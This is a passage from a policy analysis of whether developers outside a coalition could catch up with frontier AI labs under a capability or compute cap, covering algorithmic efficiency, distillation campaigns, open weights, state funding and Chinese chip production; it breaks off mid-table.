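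R1 still came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on some tests, about four months after OpenAI had shown an early version of o1. Epoch's speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times its estimate for R1. The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built it on an older model with little extra training. If general progress cut the compute needed tenfold every four months, it would cut it a thousandfold in a year, which is far above even MIRI's range, so something else must explain part of the saving. OpenAI may have used more compute than it needed to train o1, the two models were close only on some tests, and DeepSeek knew from o1 that reasoning models worked.

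Followers often have that last advantage. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

Epoch AI nevertheless concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference through efficiency. One of its main arguments is that most improvements help both sides. DeepSeek can learn from OpenAI, but OpenAI can also read DeepSeek's papers, and if both adopt the same technique, the tenfold gap remains. This is a good argument about a race, and it fits the fact that Chinese developers were still months behind in 2026. It is much less reassuring about a cap, because once the leaders have stopped, an outsider gains on them with every technique it adopts, even if they have adopted it too.

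### When the leaders stop experimenting

Restraint might also slow progress in methods. Testing a new idea often takes a lot of compute, particularly to see whether it still works in a big model. Epoch AI notes that many of the most important advances, including reasoning models and the scaling laws developers use to plan training runs, came from OpenAI and Google. If companies like these stopped large experiments, outsiders would have fewer new ideas to copy.

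Some methods also save much more compute in large models than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without improvements invented over the previous decade. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying their separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding estimates for untested improvements still left the total below 100, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

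Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives about 77 times. When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the budgets of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. Measured logarithmically, 88 percent of that gain came from the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, two changes whose benefit depends on scale.

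At the tiny scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, methods may have improved only about 20-fold over the whole period, or roughly 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, closing a tenfold gap without more compute would take more than eight years. This result needs some caution because the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so any conclusion about bigger ones is extrapolation. The work also stops at 2023 and doesn't cover reasoning.

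Scale dependence mostly holds back developers who would never reach the cap anyway, and it matters much less for the outsiders that a coalition has most reason to fear. In the extrapolation, the efficiency of transformers relative to LSTMs grew by about 63 percent a year while training compute grew 4.1-fold, so the advantage slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. If a future method behaved the same way, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would get a little under half the leaders' saving. That is a real handicap, but it is far smaller than the handicap of a hobbyist working at 10¹⁶ FLOP, one fifty-billionth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

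It also means that an outsider whose compute is growing benefits both from the extra operations and from its existing methods working better at the larger scale. The table of catch-up times leaves out the second gain, so its bottom row may overstate how long an outsider would take to catch up with the coalition.

Research among the leaders would not necessarily stop either. A cap on capability would still let members look for cheaper ways to train and run the models they are allowed to have, and with no better model to sell, they would have a strong commercial reason to do so. If researchers published those methods or took them to new employers, outsiders would catch up faster. DeepSeek and other outsiders also invent their own methods. Progress would probably slow, which would delay outsiders without stopping them. If the yearly factor fell from 6 to 3 when the leaders stopped, closing a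 tenfold gap would take 2.1 years instead of 1.3. If the factor fell to 2, it would take 3.3 years.

### Diminishing returns

The scale argument favours rich developers, but diminishing returns favour poor ones. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a leader whose spending on training grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and methods that improve 2.8-fold. They assume that a model's error in predicting text falls towards a minimum according to a scaling law:

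error above the minimum = A × C^(−0.155)

Here C is effective compute and A is a constant. Because the exponent is small, each further reduction in error takes a much larger multiple of compute. If both developers start with the same $1,000, the leader's advantage grows for a little over three years and then shrinks. After ten years the leader would be spending more than $300 million on a model, and the difference in error would be less than half its peak.

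The evidence on real models is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models in a fixed, low price range quickly approached the best models on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but the gap between models of a fixed size and the best models seemed to stay constant or grow. A small difference in prediction error can also accompany a large difference in ability. Only a small part of ordinary text involves arithmetic, so a model could predict text very well and still be unable to add. In direct competition, such as a game, a competitor with a slight advantage can win most of the time.

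The same research group later narrowed the claim. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proved that followers with growing effective compute eventually converge with leaders on any measure that has an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On measures without a limit, a gap generally remains unless the measure rises extremely slowly with compute. In the paper's example, a software engineer who wants an AI system to complete tasks of a few hours correctly will eventually find cheap models almost as good as expensive ones, while an engineer who wants to hand over the longest possible task will always gain from more compute.

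Many dangerous abilities may resemble the first engineer's tasks. If a model can reliably guide a beginner through the key steps of making a biological weapon, most of the harm is already possible, and a better model adds less. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that for such abilities, controls on compute delay a rival but do not hold it back permanently. They add that other dangers have no obvious limit, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit or how well it adapts to active defences.

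Under a cap, outsiders eventually reach the permitted level on either kind of measure, because the level has stopped moving. Diminishing returns matter more before and after they reach it. With the exponent of 0.155, if a developer has a tenth of the leaders' effective compute, the gap between its error and the minimum is only about 43 percent larger than theirs. Its models may therefore be good enough to take many of the coalition's customers well before it catches up, and members may start to feel pressure to leave once that happens.

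The same arithmetic helps the coalition once an outsider reaches the cap. Halving the remaining error takes about 90 times as much effective compute, which the outsider would need about four more years to reach at g = 3, or two and a half at g = 6. The first developer to break the cap would therefore probably exceed it by a small margin. But if the coalition sets the cap just below a dangerous threshold, a small margin is enough to cross that threshold.

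### Fixed caps on compute

A coalition might limit training compute instead of capability, for example to the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4. But the same compute yields a more capable model each year as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a model trained at the limit after two years would have nine times the effective compute of one trained at the start. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, it would have 36 times as much.

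Members would benefit from better methods too, so a fixed compute cap would slow the frontier without stopping it. On the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues constructed, better methods alone add about 0.3 units of capability a year, compared with the 0.55 the frontier gained when compute was also growing. A fixed cap would therefore slow progress by a little less than half, but the estimate for better methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so the reduction could be anywhere from a tenth to four fifths.

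However, such a cap protects the members' lead better than a cap on capability does. If everybody has access to the same new methods, an outsider gains nothing on members by adopting them and has to close the gap with more operations. With chips improving 49 percent a year, closing a tenfold gap would take 5.8 years at constant spending, or 2.1 years if the outsider doubled its spending every year. Under a cap on capability, with methods also improving threefold a year, it would take 1.5 and 1.1 years respectively. The coalition gets this extra time by letting its own models become more capable, which the restraint was supposed to prevent.

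To hold effective compute constant, the coalition would have to keep lowering the limit. If methods improved threefold a year, a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 5.6 × 10²⁵ after two years and 6 × 10²⁴ after four, not far above what DeepSeek used for R1. American rules have focused on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and European rules on those trained with more than 10²⁵. At the same rate of progress, a developer could reproduce a model trained at the American threshold about two years later while staying under the European one. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that restricting total compute will be enough to keep frontier capability from spreading.

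A falling limit also applies to more and more developers. If a run like Grok 4's costs between $500 million and $1 billion today, and both methods and chips keep improving at these rates, the same capability would cost about $25 to $50 million after two years and $1.3 to $2.5 million after four. The trend is uncertain, especially over four years, and costs may fall more slowly because many methods depend on scale. Even so, a rule that at first covered a few companies would eventually have to cover start-ups and university groups, whose clusters are far harder to find.

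The coalition would also have to choose how fast to lower the limit without knowing how fast methods were improving. If it cut the limit to a third each year while methods improved sixfold, the effective compute of the largest permitted model would still double every year. If methods improved only twofold, the limit would tighten faster than intended, and members would have to give up capabilities they had already been allowed to build.

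## How outsiders copy from the leaders

Cheaper chips and better methods help outsiders slowly, and many progress faster by also learning from the leaders' models. This copying helps developers with few chips stay close to the frontier, but it also makes their progress depend partly on the leaders. Restraint by the leaders could therefore slow some developers that never agreed to it.

### How far behind outsiders are

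Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. For each day up to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This rule favours open-weight models, because it counts one as level if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 percent of the recalculations that allow for errors in the scores. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

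The seven-month average lag for Chinese models comes from a separate Epoch AI comparison, which covers 2023 to the end of 2025 and found gaps of four to 14 months. It treats models as equal if their scores are within one point. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons largely cover the same developers. An earlier Epoch analysis put the open-weight lag at three months for 2023 to October 2025, so the difference between four and seven months probably comes more from how the lags were measured than from any sudden gain in 2026.

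According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 were about level on cyber tasks with closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A joint US-UK assessment also put Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR, although Moonshot claimed to match the best American models.

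The gap between Chinese and American models may now be widening. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, cites an Epoch comparison that put GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests that the lag could reach nine months as the United States restricts chip rentals and American developers block copying.

These figures may all understate the American lead. They date models by public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead for this reason. Epoch also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI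 Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that progress is visible only when somebody releases a model, so the measured lag can jump by months in a day.

### Sixteen times the compute, half a year ahead

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that the 16-fold American compute advantage should put the leading US developers about 13 months ahead, based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. The institute also estimates, partly from DeepSeek's own experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for the Chinese developers. That would leave a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch measured.

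The 13-month figure depends on how fast the frontier normally moves. Under the catch-up formula, 16-fold compute gives a lead of 13 months if the leaders' effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, which is roughly the result of training compute growing fivefold and methods improving 2.6-fold. If methods improve sixfold, the lead falls to ten months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, which would make the lead from a 16-fold advantage 14 to 29 months. So if copying explains the whole difference between the predicted and the measured lead, it might account for about three months to nearly two years of Chinese progress.

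Recovering half the time also means closing less than half the compute gap. Because time grows with the logarithm of compute, recovering 6.5 of 13 months is equivalent to a fourfold gain in compute, and a fourfold gap remains.

ChinaTalk's adjustments are hard to reconcile with this sum. It estimates that the true American lead is about nine months and that all forms of copying combined save Chinese developers more than 6.5 months. Without copying, Chinese developers would then be more than 15 months behind, which exceeds the 13 months attributed to compute. Either compute accounts for more of the gap than the institute assumed, American developers have other advantages, or one of the adjustments is too large.

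Individual models can differ widely from these averages. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored about as well on Epoch's index as Grok 4 had six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about one eighty-sixth of Grok 4's total. Six months of better methods would explain a factor of perhaps two to five. Epoch also thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored a little higher than either, may have used only 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, though that estimate is speculative. The choice of leader therefore affects the measured compute gap about as much as any copying does.

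### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. In testimony to the Senate, Toner (2026) cites a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean as its origin. In the original method, the student learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. A customer of ChatGPT or Claude normally sees only the text that the model finally produced, so outsiders use a simpler version:

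1. They collect prompts that call for the skill they want, such as repairing a faulty program.
2. They send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers, including any reasoning it shows.
3. They throw out bad answers, for example by running the code or checking a mathematical result.
4. They train the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, just as it earlier learned to predict ordinary text.

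According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the ability of a model trained on another model's outputs depends partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and how much compute the copier has for training.

Copying saves money mainly by avoiding trial and error. The leaders have no stronger model to learn from, so they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and whatever led to success is strengthened. A model that nearly always fails learns little from each attempt, whereas a stronger model's answer shows it every step of a successful one. American companies now use more than half of their computing for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. As that share grows, copiers may be able to save on a larger part of what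 the leaders spend.

DeepSeek provided the best public test when it used R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on them. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token, and R1 has many more parameters in total.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
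|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matched R1 on MATH but fell more than 20 points behind on the other two tests. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH but only severalfold on GPQA. Judging by MATH alone would therefore exaggerate how much distillation lowers the barrier.

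These students also started with a large advantage, because Alibaba had already paid to pre-train them. The experiment measures what distillation adds to a decent model, so it provides little evidence about what an outsider could achieve without one. All the students were smaller than their teacher. An outsider that wants to match a frontier model's full range of abilities probably needs a student of similar size, and has to pay for it.

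Evidence from a wider range of tests is limited. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch treats as distilled versions of its larger ones, may have several times fewer parameters. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini models do clearly worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

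### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to train their own. MiniMax accounted for some 13 million, mostly about agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps by itself. OpenAI said that similar attempts on ChatGPT aimed to recreate its whole training process, according to Wildeford in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. Just Security reports that OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written programs to gather outputs in bulk and used disguised third-party services to get around its access restrictions.

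Lambert suggests that each exchange might have contained about 10,000 tokens. At that length, even 10 million exchanges would have given MiniMax 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for its Qwen students. Lambert thinks this much data could noticeably improve a model. But his newsletter's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the actual effect of the campaigns "very mixed". Nobody outside the companies knows how much use went undetected.

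Anthropic's September report described copying on a much larger scale. Hindustan Times reports that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and ChinaTalk attributes 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign. The increase since February may partly reflect better detection. Anthropic is also an interested party, because it competes with these companies and wants Congress to outlaw such campaigns. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replies that distillation is widely accepted in the industry. That is true, but it concerns whether distillation is fair, not how much it helps.

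Alibaba's part in the September report is surprising. Interconnected, a technology blog, had argued that independent Chinese developers distil because they lack good data, while the AI divisions of large internet companies can draw on their own users and would lose much less if cut off. Alibaba, one of the largest of those companies, may not have needed the data badly, but it probably would not have gone to the trouble of 151 million exchanges for data it could easily do without.

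The American developers have since made copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect mass collection of their outputs. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Anthropic also charges for requests that its model refuses as suspected distillation. It reports that such measures have so far cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 percent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

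If a cut of that size applied to the 180 million messages, between 1.8 and 18 million would still get through every five months. The upper figure is more than Anthropic reported in February. Copiers can also adapt. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers provide access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on these reconstructions improved substantially.

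Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. A single-number answer reveals little about how the model found it. In agentic coding, however, customers can see the files a model edits and the tests it runs, and a copier can check whether the program works. Coding is also where Chinese models are closest to American ones. ChinaTalk considers coding ability perhaps the biggest safety concern, because a model that programs well can help build its successor or attack other people's computers.

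### Does distillation make up for missing chips?

In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho thinks copying makes a tenfold compute gap several times smaller but doesn't close it. Unlike most improvements in method, distillation helps followers more than leaders, because only followers have a better model to learn from.

Ho gives several reasons why distillation falls short. A much smaller student model can't hold all of its teacher's knowledge, and Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may be strong mainly on popular tests. The follower still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning to make a model reason well in many settings, and the leaders can withhold their best models. Ho calls his estimate of a severalfold gain a weak guess. It agrees with the fourfold gain implied by the Institute for Progress, but both drew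 on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, so the agreement adds little evidence.

The saving can be much greater for a narrow skill, which may be what a coalition is worried about. The White House maintained in an April 2026 memorandum that distilled copies don't reach the original's full performance and only appear comparable on selected tests. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true and gave the cybersecurity abilities of GLM 5.1 as an example. A copier could therefore exceed a cap in one dangerous area with a model that is still worse overall.

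Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, argues that people have oversold distillation and that Chinese progress would continue without it. He says developers mostly use another model's answers to give their own model a first grasp of a kind of problem. The big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, and training on another model's answers at that stage does harm. The hard parts are building varied tasks and reliable ways to check solutions, which developers must do themselves anyway.

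A developer does not strictly need to start by copying another model's outputs. DeepSeek's original work on R1 included a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, which worked, although the model was less efficient to train and behaved a little oddly. Chinese companies could also pay their own experts to write out solutions, as American developers do through data suppliers that earn billions of dollars. Millidge thinks Chinese developers distil from American models because this is cheaper and easier than distilling from people, as American developers do.

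Much of Millidge's argument is compatible with Ho's. Both think a follower has to do its own reinforcement learning, and neither thinks blocking access would stop Chinese developers altogether, but they disagree about how much it would slow them. Millidge's substitutes for distillation all have drawbacks. Human experts are slow and expensive, and learning without a copied start takes more compute, which is what Chinese developers lack most. He makes a good case that distillation isn't essential, but losing it could still slow followers. The evidence fits a delay of several months better than no delay, though a figure as exact as 6.5 months deserves little trust.

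In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told staff that the company would not distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites one report that attributed the decision to fear of the White House, and another that paraphrased Zhang as saying that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever allow ByteDance to overtake. Hindustan Times reports that Zhang acknowledged the decision was making the company fall behind, which supports the view that distillation matters, at least in the short run. Because ByteDance has other income and can wait, its progress over the next year or two may show how quickly a well-funded developer can replace what it used to copy.

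### Methods, people and theft

Outsiders also learn from what the leaders publish. OpenAI described GPT-3's design, data and training in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. The leaders now publish much less, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues think most frontier developers in the United States and China probably understand the general technical trends equally well. The remaining secrets are mostly specific recent breakthroughs.

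DeepSeek was not the only follower to benefit from knowing that o1 worked. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had its own reasoning model within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. A coalition that kept its methods secret but advertised its results would still help outsiders decide what to research.

Followers can also buy some of this knowledge. Frontier developers pay high prices for new datasets and for the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, and the suppliers often sell the same material to more buyers for much less a few months later. In ChinaTalk's example, a developer that waits gets the same result for a tenth of the price. This advantage would shrink under a cap if the leaders stopped ordering new material, because someone has to pay the high price first.

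Researchers take ideas with them when they change employers, and they move both to and from the leading companies. Some have gone from OpenAI to Mistral, and many leave universities for companies with more chips. Higher pay helps the leaders attract and keep researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and still earn about twice as much after adjusting for differences in prices. Restraint could weaken this advantage, because a researcher who joined a company to build the most capable models might leave when it stopped building them, and would know its best methods.

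Theft could help an outsider more than anything else on this list. CNAS (2026) names industrial espionage as one of the three means by which China tries to overcome its shortage of compute, alongside distillation and ways around the chip controls. An outsider that stole only training methods would still have to pay for a training run. If it stole the weights of the coalition's best model, it would reach the cap at once for the price of the chips needed to run the model, and could then train it further. A cap makes such a theft more valuable because the stolen model stays at the frontier for as long as the cap holds.

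### Weights the members publish themselves

Coalition members could also give outsiders the same thing legally by releasing open models. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", and many other models were built on the company's Llama models. By April 2026, when Epoch AI reviewed the subject, Meta had reportedly decided to keep its next model closed, but then made plans to release open versions eventually. Baidu moved in the other direction, giving up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek published R1.

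American developers that still publish weights have generally held back their best models. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later. The open model scored about 141 on the Epoch AI index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. It was roughly level with o3-mini, which OpenAI had released that January.

That practice is fairly safe for a leader in a race, because by the time outsiders have an old model it has a better one. It isn't safe under a cap, because a member that kept publishing models about six months behind its best would publish one at the cap about six months after the frontier stopped. Outsiders could then reach the permitted level without raising billions, finding 100,000 chips or evading detection. Published weights also let a copier use distillation in its original form, with the teacher's full probabilities, and no company can limit the number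 of questions. An agreement on capability would therefore need a rule on open weights, at least for models near the cap.

### What happens when the leaders stop

When British colonies held back rubber, growers in the Dutch East Indies lost nothing they needed for increasing production. But an AI developer that copies relies on the coalition for part of what it uses to expand. The Hindustan Times article compares such a developer to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but doesn't overtake it.

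How much this helps the coalition depends on whether outsiders want only to reach the cap or to exceed it. Suppose an outsider is 6.5 months behind the leaders and would be 13 months behind without copying, in line with the Institute for Progress estimate. The leaders stop improving their models but keep selling the best one. If the outsider's compute keeps growing and its methods keep improving as before, it catches up in about 6.5 months with the help of copying that model. It then has nothing better to copy. Its own resources would have taken it only to where the leaders were 6.5 months before they stopped, so it may need another 6.5 months before it can exceed the cap. In this simplified case, copying halves the time it takes to reach the cap but doesn't let the outsider exceed it any sooner.

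The second half of that wait is the least certain. An outsider at the cap has a model as good as the leaders' best and could use it to generate data and make further attempts at hard problems. If Millidge is right that reinforcement learning provides the big gains once a model has some initial ability, copied ability should be a good base for further progress, and the wait could be short. Zhang's remarks, however, suggest that companies that depend on copying fail to build what they need to lead. The record can't settle this because, although American developers have built every frontier model on Epoch AI's index since 2023, they never paused long enough for anyone to try to pass them.

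If members also withheld their best models, outsiders could no longer learn from them, and in the same example an outsider might need the full 13 months to reach the cap. Withholding would cost members much of their revenue, unless they could sell to trusted customers without the outputs leaking. If members slowed down without withholding their models, the effect would be intermediate, because outsiders would still get new material to copy, but less often.

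Outsiders no longer depend on the developers who restrain themselves if another leader stays at the frontier. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped while Google continued, outsiders could send their prompts to Google's models instead. Chinese developers already seem to switch readily between the models they copy from. One analysis of the words that different models overuse suggests that DeepSeek moved from OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini, though Epoch AI treats this analysis with caution. A coalition without one of the leaders would therefore lose much of the benefit of outsiders' dependence, and it would also have a competitor ahead of it.

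Outsiders' dependence on the leaders would also fade with time. Outsiders keep the data they have already collected, and a developer that loses access to a leader's model has a strong reason to hire experts and build its own training tasks. Estimates from 2026 describe companies that could copy cheaply, so they are a better guide to the first months of a pause than to its third year. For developers that expect to slow down later, blocking distillation now protects their revenue and their lead, but it also pushes outsiders to become self-sufficient before the restraint begins.

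Outsiders can also learn from each other, and Millidge notes that Chinese developers already do. Once one outsider passed the cap, the others would learn from its models, and if it published its weights, they would no longer need the coalition's models.

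## Governments as funders of new entrants

Better methods and copying make the frontier cheaper to reach, but a private outsider still has to persuade investors that they will get their money back. A government can fund a frontier model from taxes and accept recovering none of the cost if the model makes the country safer or less dependent on other countries. Falling prices, or a coalition that suddenly resumed development, might ruin a private investor but would matter much less to a government. If governments funded new entrants, the capital barrier would keep out only developers that need to make a profit.

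### What a state can and can't supply

States can supply money most easily, followed by land, electricity and customers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes Chinese governments offering several of these. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half. Beijing subsidises access to AI models and the purchase of licences for them, which brings developers customers they might not otherwise find.

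Cheap power saves little relative to the cost of a cluster. A cluster of about 100,000 GPUs that draws 150 megawatts uses about 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of eight cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $105 million, so halving the price would save about $50 million a year on a cluster worth $3 to $5 billion. Luong also notes that data centres in the three regions were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity, even though Chinese developers were short of compute. Governments can apparently build data centres faster than they can find good chips or customers for them.

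A government can also order companies to provide compute. The Chinese government, for example, could require Chinese companies to lend it a tenth of their chips for one large training run. A private entrant would have to outbid the companies' customers for the same chips.

A government can't quickly get more advanced chips, or more people who have trained frontier models, by spending money or issuing commands. TSMC won't fill an order that American export law forbids, whatever the buyer offers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Meta struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. A ministry paying civil-service salaries would find hiring even harder, although a state can avoid those salary limits by financing a company.

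### Promises and budgets

In testimony to a House committee, Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, put China's new national venture capital fund at $138 billion. When officials presented the fund in 2025, they expected to raise the money over about 20 years, partly from private investors. Spread evenly, it would provide about $7 billion a year for AI, robotics and other technologies, compared with the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

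Chinese companies are already spending more than that, though estimates of how much vary. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that five Chinese cloud providers invested less than $40 billion in 2025, compared with at least $350 billion for four American companies. Bank of America forecast $98 billion for all of China, which may include government projects that the Bloomberg estimate leaves out. Alibaba alone plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is a little over a third of OpenAI's compute budget.

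The best Chinese models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, come from companies rather than state laboratories, so calling them state-funded is only loosely accurate. In Luong's comparison of 2025 models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used the most training compute of any Chinese model, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3 percent of what xAI used for Grok 4.

The European Union's programme is more clearly public, but in late 2025 most of it was still a plan. Abecassis and colleagues put EU commitments at more than €20 billion, a little under half of OpenAI's budget for one year. The Jupiter supercomputer in Germany was already running with 24,000 GPUs, and five "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 specialised AI chips, were due by 2027. Europe's best-known recent model, Mistral Large 3, came from a privately financed company.

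Abu Dhabi started earlier. In 2023 its government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B, then one of the strongest open-weight models. Training its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1 percent of Grok 4's total. The institute rented the chips from Amazon. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and several American companies announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. At the cost per megawatt of today's clusters, it would cost $23 to $28 billion, about half of OpenAI's yearly compute budget. But OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, and the chips need American export licences. With this project, Abu Dhabi is helping a leading American developer expand rather than building a competitor that would ignore American restraint.

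South Korea's public share is much smaller. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 GPUs, mostly for companies such as Samsung and Naver, with up to 50,000 for the government's own programme. At roughly $40,000 per chip, the government's GPUs would cost about $2 billion, or 4 percent of OpenAI's compute budget. But Nvidia's current chips have more than twice the peak speed of an H100, so 50,000 of them could repeat Grok 4's training run in under 100 days.

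### Pooling compute among middle powers

Abecassis and colleagues, 29 researchers from universities and policy institutes including Oxford, propose that countries other than the United States and China build frontier models together. Serving costs rise with the number of users, but training costs don't, so ten countries can split the cost of training one model. They argue that almost none of these countries could sustain a frontier programme alone, and that the few that could would need something like a wartime economy.

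The G7 countries other than the United States had an estimated 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. These figures come from an Epoch AI dataset of identified clusters and add up to about 1.4 million, while chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. The true totals must be many times higher, and the proportions may also be wrong because some countries' clusters are easier to identify. Even 79,000 H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 130 days if their owners used them for nothing else and could link them well enough.

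The proposal is more convincing about reaching the frontier than about staying there. Abecassis and colleagues think that existing and planned compute would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up would take much more investment. They project that the leading training cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. With a cap agreed in 2026, even a slow-moving partnership would avoid most of that increase.

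The proposal's promised advantage in researchers is weaker. Of the 100 most cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes people who left long ago for American companies. The hope is that a worthwhile project and good pay would bring many of them home. The proposal also acknowledges that slow decisions by consensus have held back some earlier international projects.

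This would still run on American-designed chips, so the partnership could hardly defy a restraint that the US government wanted to enforce. It could, however, continue during a purely voluntary American pause.

### Chinese chips in 2026

China can't count on American chips, so it is trying to make its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would provide as much computing power as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, compared with 23 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. Even the Ascend 950DT, the version with the fastest memory, performs only about half as many operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

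Most of these chips depend on foreign memory or use a slower substitute:

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower conventional memory, probably Chinese |
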